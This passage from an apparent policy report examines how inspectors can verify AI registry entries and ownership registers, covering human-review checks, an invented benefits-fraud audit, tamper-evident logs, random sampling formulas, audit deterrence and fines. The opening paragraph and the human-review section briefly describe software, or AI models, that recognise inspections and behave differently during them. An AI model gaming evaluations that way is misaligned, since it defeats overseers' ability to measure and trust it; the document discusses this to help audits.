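A simple statistical tool that turns twenty facts about a person into a score can't recognise an inspection. But its provider might, and could write code that behaves differently during one. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test. An inspector who draws her test cases from ordinary use is better protected, whether it is the AI system or its provider that might recognise the inspection.

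### Human review in practice

"A person reviews every decision" is one of the most reassuring claims an entry can make, but also one of the hardest to check. It may describe a recruiter who reads each application carefully or one who approves four hundred in a morning.

An inspector can start by calculating the time available for each review. Suppose the employer in Lyon gets 4,000 applications a week and two recruiters review them, each working 35 hours. Even if they do nothing else, they have about one minute per application, so the review can't be thorough, though the claim might be literally true.

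Decision logs can also show how long each file was open, how often the reviewer disagreed with the software, and whether the reviewer opened the file before or after the employer sent the rejection. The order of events is the strongest evidence, because a reviewer who first opened the file after the rejection was sent can't have reviewed it beforehand. The rate of disagreement is harder to interpret. If recruiters accept 98% of the software's recommendations, it could mean that they approve them without thinking or that the recommendations are very good.

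A blind test can help separate these explanations. The inspector can give reviewers some old cases without the software's recommendation and compare their decisions with the ones they made when they could see it. She can also add cases with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the reviewers catch. She would have to make sure nobody lost a job or payment because of the test.

The inspector can also watch reviewers at work. A visit would show whether they know how to overrule the software and whether they have to justify doing so to a manager. But people are likely to take more care while an inspector is in the room. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares AI models that recognise tests with people in psychology studies who behave differently because they know they are being studied. The inspector can partly correct for the reviewers' extra care by checking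 logs from the weeks before she announced her visit.

Inspectors will often find no usable logs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists poor documentation and the lack of effective logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI, and reports that developers often see documentation as time-consuming and optional. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events over their lifetime, but a provider that declares its system exempt avoids this duty too. If the declaration is false, an inspector can therefore be left without the records that would have shown this.

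Technical safeguards raise the same question of whether they operate day to day. An engineer can test whether a filter blocks forbidden requests, but the operator could switch it off after the test. Reuel and colleagues list checking that safeguards are in place on deployed systems as another open problem.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

Suppose the Lyon provider registers its software in March as a searchable CV database. A rejected applicant sues in June, and the provider now wishes it had described the software differently. A well-designed registry can make it almost impossible for the provider to change the March entry secretly.

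It does this with a hash-linked log, in which each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the provider alters its March entry, the hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide the mismatch, somebody would have to alter every later entry too.

The people who run the registry could rewrite the log and recalculate the hashes, which takes a computer very little time. So a copy of the latest hash has to be kept somewhere they can't alter it. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, proposes that they lodge it at least once a day with an independent timestamp service and an independent archive. Anyone could then compare the rewritten log with the hash from March and see that they don't match.

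A digital signature proves who made an entry. The provider signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Unless somebody stole the secret key, the provider can't plausibly deny later that it made the entry.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has combined these methods for statements about software in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a 2026 standard. A company signs a statement and sends it to a log, whose operator checks the signature, records the statement and returns a receipt that others can verify. Everyone with access must see the same log, so the operator can't show one history to a regulator and another to a court. Reilly's proposal applies similar methods to an AI registry, but it is an individual's draft, not a standard.

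These records would help the applicant in Lyon, who needs to see the entry as it stood on the day she was rejected. Corrections go into the log as new entries, so the old wording stays available. If the provider admits in July that its software ranks people, everyone can see that it did so only after the lawsuit.

However, if the March entry was false, the log preserves the false entry. The operator checked that the provider signed it, but not that the software does what the entry claims. IETF acknowledges that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" but argues that it holds them accountable. Reilly writes that registers "cannot detect a determined liar", though they can record who told the lie and when. That record is useful to a prosecutor if someone finds separate evidence of the truth.

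The log also can't show a system that nobody registered. Reilly would require organisations to state regularly which parts of their business the register covers, how they looked for AI systems there and what gaps they know about. An organisation could answer that it relied on self-declaration alone, which would at least warn readers. If a reporter later found an unregistered system in a part of the business that the organisation had said was covered, she could point to a specific false claim.

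A provider can use the same methods to commit to information without publishing it. The provider publishes the hash of a confidential field and later shows the field to a regulator, who recalculates the hash to check whether the field has changed. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a reader could hash both and see which one matches, so the provider adds a secret random number before hashing. The EU could use this for its closed section on policing and migration, so that the public could tell whether anyone had altered the entries without being able to read them.

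Reilly expects the most likely failure to be that readers take a verified record to mean a system is well run. The draft therefore advises against describing verified records with words such as "compliant" or "safe". Readers could already make a similar mistake with the "Verified" label on the UK company register.

### A benefits-fraud tool from entry to verdict

The following case is invented, but an inspector could use the same methods today. A public agency pays housing benefit and buys a tool that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. Staff call a claim "flagged" if it scores above 70. The vendor and the agency file a joint entry in March 2026. An inspector examines it in November, using records from July to September, when the tool flagged 6,000 claims.

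| Field | What the entry claims | What the inspector finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity | A software company in Dublin | The Irish company register lists it | True |
| Market status | In use at the agency | Contract and invoices agree | True |
| Intended purpose | Ranks claims for manual review | The manual also explains how to stop payments automatically | Incomplete |
| Actual use | Staff use scores to choose which claims to review first | Since July the tool has also stopped payments | Out of date |
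| Underlying model | Decision trees, version 3.1 | Version 3.2, which the vendor retrained in June | Out of date |
| Training compute | Under an hour on an office computer | No reason to check | Unchecked |
| Test results | 96% of flagged claims involve fraud or error | Caseworkers agreed with 96% of flags, but a blind review found problems in 47% | Misleading |
| Safeguards | Does not use nationality | Changing only a claimant's preferred language raises the score | True but misleading |
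| Human oversight | A caseworker reviews every flagged claim before a payment stops | 1,450 payments stopped before anyone opened the file | False |
| Incidents | None | An appeals body restored 212 payments | Unclear |

The inspector confirms the provider and the contract in an afternoon. She spends the next day on the manual and finds a setting that stops payment on any claim scoring 90 or more. This gives her a reason to ask for the logs, which show that someone at the agency turned the setting on in July.

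The logs also show that caseworkers eventually opened all 6,000 flagged claims, for a median of 50 seconds each. They agreed with the tool in 5,760 cases, or 96%, so she has reproduced the declared test result. That result is nearly worthless, because the vendor counted a claim as fraud or error whenever a caseworker agreed with the score. Careless work by caseworkers therefore made the tool appear more accurate.

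To get a better figure, she picks 200 flagged claims at random and asks two experienced investigators to examine each one without seeing the score or the outcome. They find a problem in 94, or 47%. Allowing for chance, the figure for all 6,000 is probably between 40% and 54%. Some of the gap might come from evidence that never reached the file, such as a phone call, but caseworkers who spent 50 seconds on a claim had little time for calls. Each investigator spends 45 minutes per claim, so this step takes 300 hours, more than the rest of the check combined.

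To check the safeguard, an engineer confirms that the tool has no field for nationality. He then copies 100 old claims, changes only the claimant's preferred language, and finds that their average score rises by nine points. The entry is accurate, but anyone who took it to promise foreigners equal treatment would be wrong.

She can't judge the entry on incidents, because the appeals body restored 212 payments and the form had no rule on whether a successful appeal counts as an incident. She skips training compute because a model this small is far below any threshold, and the answer wouldn't change what she does next.

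The June retraining needs only a line in the change log, unless it moved a result outside the declared range. The July setting needs a new entry, because the tool now stops people's money without a person's approval. If the registry keeps a tamper-evident log, the dates will also show that the claim about human review may well have been true in March and became false when the agency changed the setting, possibly without the vendor's knowledge.

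The corrected entry can wait a few weeks. The inspector should write to the agency first and ask it to turn off the automatic stops and reopen the 1,450 cases, since the blind review suggests that many of those claimants had done nothing wrong.

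## How sampling audits measure and deter false entries

The inspector in the benefits case needed well over 300 hours to check a single entry. No regulator could spend that long on every entry in a large registry, so it has to choose which ones to examine. Complaints and tips can lead it to some false entries, but it has to pick entries at random to estimate how many others there are.

### What tips leave out

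In Denmark, banks, auditors and lawyers have a duty to report discrepancies in ownership entries to Erhvervsstyrelsen, the Danish Business Authority, which keeps the register. It received 878 reports in 2021 and 486 in 2022. Erhvervsstyrelsen (2023) judged that the fall didn't necessarily mean fewer discrepancies, and began reminding the professions of their duty. By 2025 the number had risen to 1,332, according to Erhvervsstyrelsen's *Årsberetning 2025* (2026). Banks sent 1,290 of these. Lawyers sent none, as in each of the previous four years.

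The number of these reports nearly halved in a year and then almost tripled, probably because banks became less diligent about reporting and then more diligent. The reports are therefore an unreliable measure of accuracy.

In a simple random sample, every entry has the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone has complained about it. The Lyon software is as likely to be selected as a product that has been in the newspapers. The share of false entries in the sample is therefore a fair estimate of the share on the whole register, and the regulator can calculate its likely error.

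### How many audits it takes to find one false entry

Suppose 5% of the entries on a large register are false. One random audit has a 95% chance of landing on a true entry, and two audits have a 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, chance of both doing so. In general, if a share p of the entries is false, the chance that n audits all land on true ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. A regulator that wants a 95% chance of meeting at least one false entry needs to get this figure down to 5%, which takes

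n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

audits, where ln is the natural logarithm. When p is 0.05, the answer is 58.4, so the regulator needs 59 audits.

This assumes that auditors recognise every false entry they examine. If they catch only half, each audit has a 2.5% chance of exposing a false entry, and the formula gives 119 audits.

If a regulator finds no false entries in 59 random audits, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, or below 10% if its auditors catch only half of the false entries they examine. In 2025 Companies House identified no overseas entities that had broken the beneficial ownership rules. That result would be reassuring if it came from a few hundred thorough random audits, but it is almost no evidence that the register is accurate if Companies House examined few entries.

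### How many audits it takes to measure the error rate

Finding one false entry shows only that the rate isn't zero. To estimate the rate itself, the regulator needs a guess at the answer (p) and a margin of error it can accept (e). The number of audits for a large register is

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, and with it about 95 samples in 100 will give an estimate within the margin. For a rate near 20% and a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05², or about 246 audits. A regulator with no idea of the rate can use 50%, which gives the largest sample, 385 audits.

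The formula doesn't include the size of the register, so a random sample of 246 entries is about as informative for a register of 5 million as for one of 50,000.

Size starts to matter when the sample is a large part of the register. Once an auditor has examined an entry, chance no longer plays any role in what the regulator knows about it, so only the unexamined entries contribute to the sampling error. If she examines all of them, there is none left. Statisticians allow for this with the finite-population correction, which for a register of N entries reduces the sample to

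n = n₀ ÷ (1 + (n₀ − 1) ÷ N)

US federal agencies label 445 of their AI uses high-impact. For a register of that size, the finite population correction reduces the required sample from 246 entries to 159.

Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the sample for a large register, to 984 audits, while a margin of ten points requires only 62. Even a rough estimate can settle a disagreement, such as the one between Advani et al. and Tax Policy Associates over whether most of the overseas entities that report no owner are telling the truth. Randomly auditing about 93 of the 2,300 such entities on the ROE in 2023 would have shown the share of false claims to within ten points, whatever that share was.

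The formulas account for sampling error, but not for providers that refuse to cooperate. Suppose the regulator selects 159 entries, completes 129 audits and finds 26 false entries, while 30 providers never send their documents. The rate among the completed audits is 20%. Across the whole sample, it could be as low as 16%, if none of the 30 unaudited entries are false, or as high as 35%, if all of them are. Some providers may well have withheld their documents because their entries were false.

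The formulas also do not account for poor auditing. If auditors catch only half of the false entries, a register that is 40% false will appear to be 20% false, however large the sample. The regulator can test for this by having a second, more experienced team repeat a random selection of the audits.

### Random and targeted selection

Most regulators choose what to audit by risk, because they want to catch as many false entries as possible. The results depend on that choice, so they don't measure the register's overall error rate. For example, Erhvervsstyrelsen's *Årsberetning 2019* (2020) describes three groups of company filings that staff examined before accepting them, mostly for defects such as missing signatures or missing proof of capital.

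| Why the authority chose the filing | Filings examined | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Data tools such as machine learning rated it likely to break company law | 4,906 | About 40% |
| The authority had restricted the person who filed it | 2,616 | About 10% |
| Other warning signs, such as a person with no known address | 768 | About 20% |

Companies made about 381,000 filings that year, and the authority examined roughly 2% of them. The refusal rates suggest that its software was better than its other methods at finding bad filings, but none of the three rates applies to the 98% of filings it did not examine.

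A targeted investigation can have an even higher success rate. The Danish authority suspected an adviser of lending a network of companies to people involved in economic crime. It first checked the ownership of 15 of these companies, then of 18 more that liquidators found while going through the first group's affairs. It struck off about 30 of the 33 or sent them to court to be dissolved. Because the authority checked these companies for their links to a suspected network, the rate of about nine in ten can't be used to estimate how many Danish companies hide their owners.

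Regulators can combine targeted and random audits if they keep the groups separate. Suppose an AI registry has 1,000 entries. The regulator examines all 70 systems that providers have declared high-risk, because errors there could do the most harm, and 30 others that tips or software have flagged. It then draws 150 at random from the remaining 900. An entry counts as false if any important claim in it is untrue.

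| Group | Entries | Audited | False entries found | False entries estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared high-risk | 70 | 70 | 14 | 14 |
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Everything else | 900 | 150 | 9 | 54 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 41 | 86 |

Each randomly chosen entry represents six entries in its group, so the nine false ones imply 54 in that group. The estimated error rate for the whole registry is 8.6%, and allowing for chance it is probably between 6% and 13%. Dividing the 41 false entries found by the 250 checked would give 16.4%, almost double the estimate, because the regulator checked a larger share of the entries it expected to be false.

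The flagged entries were ten times as likely to be false as the rest, so targeting them was worthwhile. But more than half of the estimated false entries were among the unflagged ones. For the estimate to be reliable, the regulator has to settle the list of flagged entries before it draws the sample. If it moved an entry to the flagged group after an audit found it false, its estimate of false entries among the rest would be too low.

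### Systems that nobody registered

A sample drawn from a register can't include systems that are missing from it. Auditors could examine all 445 high-impact federal entries, find every one accurate, and still miss a facial recognition system that its agency left out. To find omitted systems, they need a second list to compare with the register.

The second list can also help them estimate how many systems are on neither. Suppose an AI registry lists 200 systems. Inspectors go through procurement records without looking at the registry and find 50 systems in use, of which 20 turn out to be registered. The registry therefore includes 40% of a group that the inspectors assembled without using it. If it also includes 40% of all systems, the 200 registered ones are 40% of the total, so there are about 500:

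total = registered × found independently ÷ on both = 200 × 50 ÷ 20 = 500

The two lists together contain 230 systems, so the estimate implies another 270 that are on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and then checking what share of a later catch is marked.

An estimate based on 20 matches is rough. Allowing only for chance, the true total could easily be anywhere from about 370 to 725, which would make the registry between 28% and 54% complete.

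The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a system's chance of being on the other, which is often false. Large suppliers probably register more reliably than small ones, and their contracts are easier to find. Say there really are 500 systems, half from large suppliers and half from small ones. Large suppliers have registered 160 of theirs, and small suppliers have registered 40. The inspectors find 45 systems from large suppliers and five from small ones. The lists still have 200 and 50 systems, but about 30 will now be on both. The formula gives a total of 333, so the registry looks 60% complete when it is 40% complete. Inspectors could make separate estimates for large and small suppliers, but five systems are too few for a useful estimate for small suppliers.

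The formula can also exaggerate how many systems are missing. This happens when people compile a list by looking for unregistered systems, because the list will then have too few matches. Reporters at New York Focus compared contract records with the state's AI inventory to find omissions. Their findings proved that the inventory had gaps, but are unsuitable for the formula because of how they were collected.

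Inspectors can also miss matches, because a contract may use a different product name from the registry. If they missed five in the first example, the true number of matches is 25 and the estimate should be 400, not 500. Advani and colleagues had the same problem with company names. They used their hand search of 100 unmatched owners to estimate that their software had missed about 700 matches, with a 95% range of 400 to 1,100. They didn't need the two-list formula, because they treated the land registry as a nearly complete list of foreign owners.

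The two lists also need to cover the same kinds of system over the same period. Procurement records don't include tools that an agency built itself or free chatbots that its staff use, and they may include software that the agency no longer uses. If agencies register in-house tools less often than purchased ones, the formula will make the registry look more complete than it is.

### Sampling in Denmark and Austria

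Denmark is the clearest example of a government auditing a sample of ownership entries. In 2019 the authority checked whether 500 selected entries were accurate and up to date, according to Open Ownership's *Use and impact of public beneficial ownership registers*. If it chose them at random, it could have estimated an error rate near 20% to within 3.5 percentage points. But Open Ownership's account doesn't include the error rate or how the authority chose the entries, so outsiders can't use it to judge the register.

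The authority has since relied more on targeting. In its 2019 report, it wrote that it began checks on existing entries with a sample and added suspicious cases. In 2022 it was still sampling ownership entries, with a special focus on companies it suspected of hiding their owners. It completed 256 checks of existing ownership entries that year, about half of them on partnerships that had not registered any owners. By 2025 it was choosing these checks by "risk and materiality", and it carried out 620 ownership checks in total, including those on new filings. A Danish law on checking companies' annual accounts, published in the official gazette, Lovtidende (2020), takes a similar approach. Checks after filing are normally risk-based, and the authority may sample at random only in special cases.

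Targeting checks is an understandable choice for an agency with limited staff, because a targeted check is more likely to find a problem. However, it means Denmark can report how many companies it caught but not what share of its register is wrong.

Austria's registry authority verifies ownership information every month on a register of roughly 400,000 companies and other entities (Open Ownership's *Verification of beneficial ownership data in Austria, Germany and Slovakia*). It also makes random checks, but according to the European e-Justice Portal (2022), these cover entities that fail to replace a notice with a new report within six weeks. A random sample of those entries could show how many of them are false, but the figure wouldn't apply to the rest of the register because those entries are already in question.

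No AI registry seems to be required to audit a random sample of its entries. The EU AI Act lets national authorities use its database when they check whether providers have classified their systems correctly, but the Act doesn't set a number of checks or require any of them to be random. The closest working model is OSHA's random inspection of American workplaces that report low injury rates.

### What random tax audits did to later returns

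Advani and colleagues recommended that Companies House run both targeted and random checks. They wanted it to think of itself as "less like HM Passport Office and more like HMRC", the UK tax authority. A passport office examines every application, while a tax authority accepts most returns as filed and audits a few. HMRC uses random audits to help estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

Random audits also let researchers measure deterrence, because the people audited differ from everyone else only by chance. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 random audits of UK tax returns and found that about one taxpayer in three had under-reported. After an audit, people reported more tax for at least five years, and the extra revenue was about one and a half times what the audits had collected directly. The change came only from people whose audits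 had found errors. The researchers think the main reason is that HMRC learns about someone's income during an audit, so the same income is harder to hide again.

If AI providers respond in the same way, an audit of the Lyon software would improve its later entries mainly because the regulator would know that the software ranks applicants. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that providers who have never been audited would become more honest.

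Better evidence on that comes from an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, which Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues describe in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. The next year it sent letters to some of the taxpayers, again chosen at random, warning that they might be audited. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither had much effect on income that employers and banks also reported, because there was almost no cheating on it already. The threat of an audit can therefore improve reporting before any audit takes place, but it is mostly useful for claims that nobody else can confirm. In an AI registry, those are claims about human review or actual use more than the provider's name.

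Tax returns are an imperfect guide to registry entries because a tax cheat usually knows what he earned, while a provider may sincerely disagree with the regulator about whether its system is high-risk. Fear of an audit may persuade the provider to read the guidelines, but it won't settle that disagreement.

A sample's deterrent effect depends on the share of entries audited, not the number. A sample of 246 would measure the UK company register well, but each of the 5.5 million companies on it would have a one in 22,000 chance of selection, and few people would change a false entry because of that. On a register of 445 systems, the same precision takes 159 audits, which give each entry a 36% chance of selection. Small AI registries can therefore get an accurate estimate and a serious deterrent from the same audits. If auditors overlook half of the false entries, the chance of being caught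 falls to 18%, and whether that is enough depends on the penalty. The regulator should also keep audited entries in the next year's draw. Otherwise, a provider that has just passed an audit knows it can change its system without being audited again that year.

### Cost, auditor skill and automated screening

The staff time a sampling programme needs depends far more on the depth of each audit than on the formulas. If a desk check of documents takes one working day and a full examination, with logs and a site visit, takes ten, desk checks of 159 entries would occupy one inspector for most of a year. Full examinations of all 159 would occupy about seven inspectors for a year. A sensible compromise would be to desk-check all 159 and fully examine a random 30 of them, which two inspectors could manage. The full examinations would give a rough estimate of how many false entries the desk checks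 had missed.

An audit that misses a false entry may do harm, which is a reason not to save money by using less experienced auditors. *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2020) followed about 7,500 self-employed Americans. Those billed for more tax after an audit reported an estimated 64% more income the following year than they otherwise would have, while those whose audits found no extra tax reported about 15% less. The audits were not random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, it is plausible that some people learned what an auditor fails to notice.

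Skilled auditors can also suspect a lie without being able to prove it. When the Danish authority asks for evidence that a new director really runs a company, it sometimes receives documents it believes are fabricated. If it can't prove this, it may have to register the person anyway and ask later for evidence of what the director has done since. That evidence is much harder to fake, because a real director will have left months of records. In 2022 the authority opened about 120 such follow-up cases. An AI regulator could treat a claim that people will review every decision the same way, accepting the entry in March and asking for the decision logs in September.

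Some registrars draw on other agencies' expertise. An Austrian draft law would have the finance police, part of the country's anti-fraud office, carry out inspections for the ownership registry, according to the Austrian Parliament. An AI registry could similarly ask labour inspectors to visit an employer's hiring department, since they already know how to observe people at work and question their managers.

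Automated screening costs little per entry, so a regulator can apply it to the whole register. Denmark's system checks each person named as an owner against the population and address registers to detect whether the person is dead, missing or a minor. It also notifies people when a company names them, so they can object. For foreign owners, it scans a passport and sends a letter to the address. A separate machine-learning model scores every company filing for fraud risk almost immediately, and staff examine filings that score above a threshold.

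Screening can also find patterns that aren't visible in any single entry. Jofre and Knobel found that about 12% of the individual owners on the UK register were linked to more than one entity, usually two, but the top five were each linked to between 654 and 1,296. They stress that this alone doesn't prove wrongdoing. An AI registry could search for identical wording in dozens of providers' exemption claims. It could also use a language model to compare each entry with the provider's website, and flag a provider that registers a "CV database" but advertises on its home page that the system finds the best candidates.

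*How Denmark is verifying beneficial ownership information* (Tax Justice Network, 2020) points out that software can't detect a convincing lie, such as a decoy owner with a valid passport, from the form alone. Filers can also avoid what the software looks for once they learn what it is.

A model trained only on targeted audits gets no data on the false entries it failed to flag. Each round of audits adds more examples of the kinds of lie that inspectors already know. Auditing a small random sample of low-scoring entries would correct this and measure how much the model misses. In 2019 the Danish authority's staff examined 8,290 filings and left about 373,000 to automatic checks. If only 1% of those were faulty, that would be about 3,700 filings, and it would take 299 random audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

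## Liability for false and missing entries

Audits that expose false entries will deter few people if filers face no consequences. Those consequences need to be more severe when filers gain more by lying or are less likely to be caught.

### When a false entry pays

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who compare the gain from an offence with the punishment, discounted by the chance of escaping it. Becker used a single probability of conviction. For a registry it helps to split that probability into three parts. A false entry pays when

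G > a × d × c × F

- G is the filer's gain, such as the cost of the duties it avoids.
- a is the chance that somebody audits the entry.
- d is the chance that the auditor recognises it as false.
- c is the share of its fines that the authority manages to collect.
- F is the fine.

Suppose the provider of the Lyon software saves €400,000 by falsely registering it as exempt. The authority audits 5% of entries, its auditors recognise half of the false ones they audit, and it collects 80% of its fines. Multiplying these rates gives 2%, so the fine has to be €400,000 ÷ 0.02, or €20 million, to cancel the gain.

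Few companies could be fined €20 million under the EU AI Act for breaching a provider's main duties. The maximum for such breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, so only a company with turnover above about €667 million could owe that much. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the somewhat larger ones that the law calls small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

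If the Lyon provider has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine is €300,000. Even if the authority caught every false entry and collected every fine, the provider would still gain €100,000. There is a good reason for the lower limit, since a €15 million fine would bankrupt the company. But with that limit, fines alone can't deter a small provider with this much to gain.

For a large provider, more frequent audits would solve the problem. The table keeps the other figures the same.

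| Share of entries audited | Chance of paying | Fine needed to cancel a €400,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | €20 million |
| 10% | 4% | €10 million |
| 20% | 8% | €5 million |
| 36% | 14.4% | €2.8 million |
| 100% | 40% | €1 million |

Becker pointed out that catching offenders costs money while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so in theory the cheapest policy is a huge fine and very few audits. In practice, an authority may be unable to impose or collect such a fine. A court may be unwilling to fine a company €20 million for one false entry, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

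These figures are also based on a single chance of an audit. If the €400,000 is four years of savings and the chance of an audit is 5% each year, the provider's overall chance of paying a fine rises to about 7.7%, and a fine of €5.2 million is enough for the expected penalty to match the savings.

The formula describes a filer who knows the chance of being caught and cares only about money. Most providers probably fill in the form honestly without calculating anything, and many would fear bad publicity more than the fine. But a registry also has to deal with providers who weigh the fine against the chance of being caught.

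### What the UK has collected

Collection has been the weakest part of the formula in the UK. By 31 March 2026, Companies House had issued 5,290 warnings to overseas entities for failing to register land they owned, and 445 penalties worth £23 million. It later reversed, waived or wrote off 144 of the penalties. It reverses a penalty it should not have issued, for example because the entity didn't have to register. It waives one after a successful appeal or explanation, and writes one off if the penalty was correct but the entity has since registered or been dissolved. The published total doesn't separate penalties issued by mistake from those that led the entity to register.

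Few of the others seem to have paid. Scottish Financial News' *UK collects just 3% of fines from offshore firms*, citing the Financial Times, reports that 14 of 444 fines had been paid. Companies House had collected £700,000 of the £22.99 million it was owed. Tax Policy Associates repeated the count of 14 in January 2026, but the figure seems to date from 2025, and Companies House may have collected more since.

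Dividing £700,000 by the 5,290 warnings gives about £132 per warned entity, or £137 if the 14 fines were of average size. This assumes that each warning went to a different entity and that nobody has paid since the count. Using the 4,800 warnings Companies House had issued by some point in 2025 gives £146.

An owner who intends to ignore the rules should expect to pay more than that, because some of the warned entities registered after getting the letter and others may never have had to register. A better estimate for such an owner is the amount collected per fine, about £1,580, compared with an average fine of nearly £52,000.

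If the authority in the Lyon example collected only 3% of its fines instead of 80%, the fine needed to deter the provider would rise from €20 million to about €533 million.

Companies House's enforcement guidance, updated in January 2026, sets the fine for each property at £10,000, £20,000 or £50,000, depending on the property's council tax band or, if it has none, on other estimates of its value. The agency reasons that a more valuable property could hide a more serious crime. But the highest fine is £50,000, so the owner of a £1.5 million flat and the owner of a £12 million house could face the same fine.

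An unpaid fine on an overseas entity that owns UK property should be easier to collect than most debts owed by offshore companies, because the property can't be moved abroad. If the entity hasn't paid after 28 days, Companies House can go to court and may obtain a charge on the property, which secures the debt against it.

Some of these debts may still be worthless. Tax Policy Associates found a Chelsea apartment registered to an Isle of Man company that had dissolved in 2021, so there is no company to fine. The Singapore company whose directors went to jail holds more than 1,000 properties, many of them apparently plots of land. At the guidance's default rate of £20,000 a plot, it could owe over £20 million, nearly as much as all the fines issued so far, but most of that is unlikely to be collected in cash.

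The standard of proof is another obstacle. Companies House needs only a suspicion to send a warning, and must then give the entity at least 28 days to respond. To issue a penalty, it has to be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that somebody committed an offence, which is the standard for a criminal conviction. That is fairly easy to prove when a company owns land and isn't on the register, but much harder when an accountant named on the register is only posing as the owner.

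This probably helps explain which offences the agency has punished. In addition to the fines for failing to register, it has issued 111 fines, averaging £5,000 each, for failing to update an entry. Its progress report lists no fines for false information on the Register of Overseas Entities (ROE). An owner could reasonably conclude that filing false information is less risky than not filing.

Criminal cases are even rarer. In the year to March 2026, Companies House sent information on 231 cases from all its registers to the Insolvency Service, which began 19 investigations. Tax Policy Associates knew of no prosecution under the ROE rules as of January 2026.

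### The first man convicted

Kevin Brewer, a businessman, set out to prove that it was far too easy to register false information. In 2013 he set up John Vincent Cable Services Ltd and named Vince Cable, then the business secretary, as its director and shareholder. For a second company he listed a member of Parliament, the minister responsible for Companies House and an Israeli who didn't exist. Each time, he told the ministers and the press what he had done, according to Scottish Legal News' *Backlash after man becomes first person convicted under laws he wanted enforced*.

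In 2018 he became the first person convicted of false filing under a 2006 law, The Independent reported. He pleaded guilty, and the court fined him £1,602 and ordered him to pay £10,462.50 in costs and a £160 surcharge. The business minister called the case proof that the government would "come down hard on people who knowingly break the law".

Brewer broke the law, and the people he named hadn't agreed to take part. But he had reported himself, so his case is almost no evidence that Companies House could catch someone filing false information. A fraudster would have learned mainly to keep quiet, and the case gave other people a new reason not to test the register.

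An AI registry could avoid this by setting rules for outside tests. For example, it could let researchers file fake entries if they tell an independent official beforehand, use only invented names and withdraw the entries within a month.

### Sanctions that need no fine

The ROE's second sanction has worked much better. An overseas entity that hasn't registered can't buy UK land, and faces restrictions on selling, leasing or mortgaging land it already holds. Buyers' lawyers and banks check the register for their own protection, so nobody has to audit the entity, prove its intent or collect money from it. That is probably why so few recent buyers are unregistered.

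The restriction doesn't affect an owner who has no plans to sell or borrow. It also requires only that an entry exist and be up to date, so a false entry can satisfy it. Many of those who now file declare no owner.

Tax Policy Associates suggests using the same pressure to improve accuracy. Companies House would send formal questions to entities with doubtful entries. If an entity didn't give a satisfactory answer, the agency would put a warning on the register and a restriction on the land. The owner of the London flat would then have to explain the entry before selling, even if nobody had yet proved it false. Companies House already has the power to demand this information, but said in its January 2026 guidance that it had not yet used it for overseas entities.

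For AI, the equivalent of being unable to sell a flat would be losing customers. The EU AI Act already does this in part. A public body that finds that a high-risk system isn't in the EU database must not use it, and must tell the provider or distributor. National authorities can also order a provider to register. If the provider still doesn't register, they can restrict sales of the high-risk system or have it withdrawn from the market.

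Private buyers have no such duty to check. An employer in Lyon that buys an unregistered ranking tool has broken no rule about registration, although the tool's provider has. Importers and distributors must check a high-risk system's paperwork and its CE marking (the label that declares conformity with EU rules) before they sell it, but the lists of what they must check don't mention registration. Adding a registration number to those lists would take little effort, and it would give AI registries a check before sale, similar to the one a buyer's lawyer makes in a property sale.

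A ban on sales would probably affect software companies sooner than landowners, because a software company needs customers every month, while the owner of a flat might not sell for thirty years. Governments could go further and ban the use of unregistered models, as Hadfield and colleagues proposed. That would work fairly well for a model that customers reach through its developer's servers. It would work badly for a model that anyone can download and run on a private computer, because users do not need a seller or supplier to run it.

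Withdrawing a system can also harm people who rely on it. If a benefits agency had to switch off its payment software overnight because the provider forgot to register, claimants would suffer for the provider's mistake. A short deadline to register, followed by a ban on new sales and only later a ban on use, would put most of the pressure on the provider.

### How much fault to require

A law on false entries also has to specify what state of mind makes a filer liable. In 2018, the offence Brewer committed applied to people who "knowingly or recklessly" gave false information, according to Kingsley Napley's *Falling Foul of False Filings* (2018). A filer is reckless if they see a real risk that a statement is false and make it anyway.

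The ROE has a stricter rule, with two levels of offence. Anyone who files materially false information "without reasonable excuse", even by accident, commits the basic offence and can face an unlimited fine. Anyone who files it knowing that it is false commits the aggravated offence, which can also bring up to two years in prison. The law doesn't define "reasonable excuse", so each case depends on its facts.

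The table applies these standards to the manager who registers the Lyon software as exempt even though it ranks applicants. The outcomes shown are likely, but the law is not settled.

| What the manager did | Knowing | Knowing or reckless | No reasonable excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the software ranks people | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Suspected it, and chose not to ask the engineers | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
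| Never read the official guidelines | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Gave a lawyer all the facts and followed the advice, which was wrong | Not liable | Not liable | Probably not liable |

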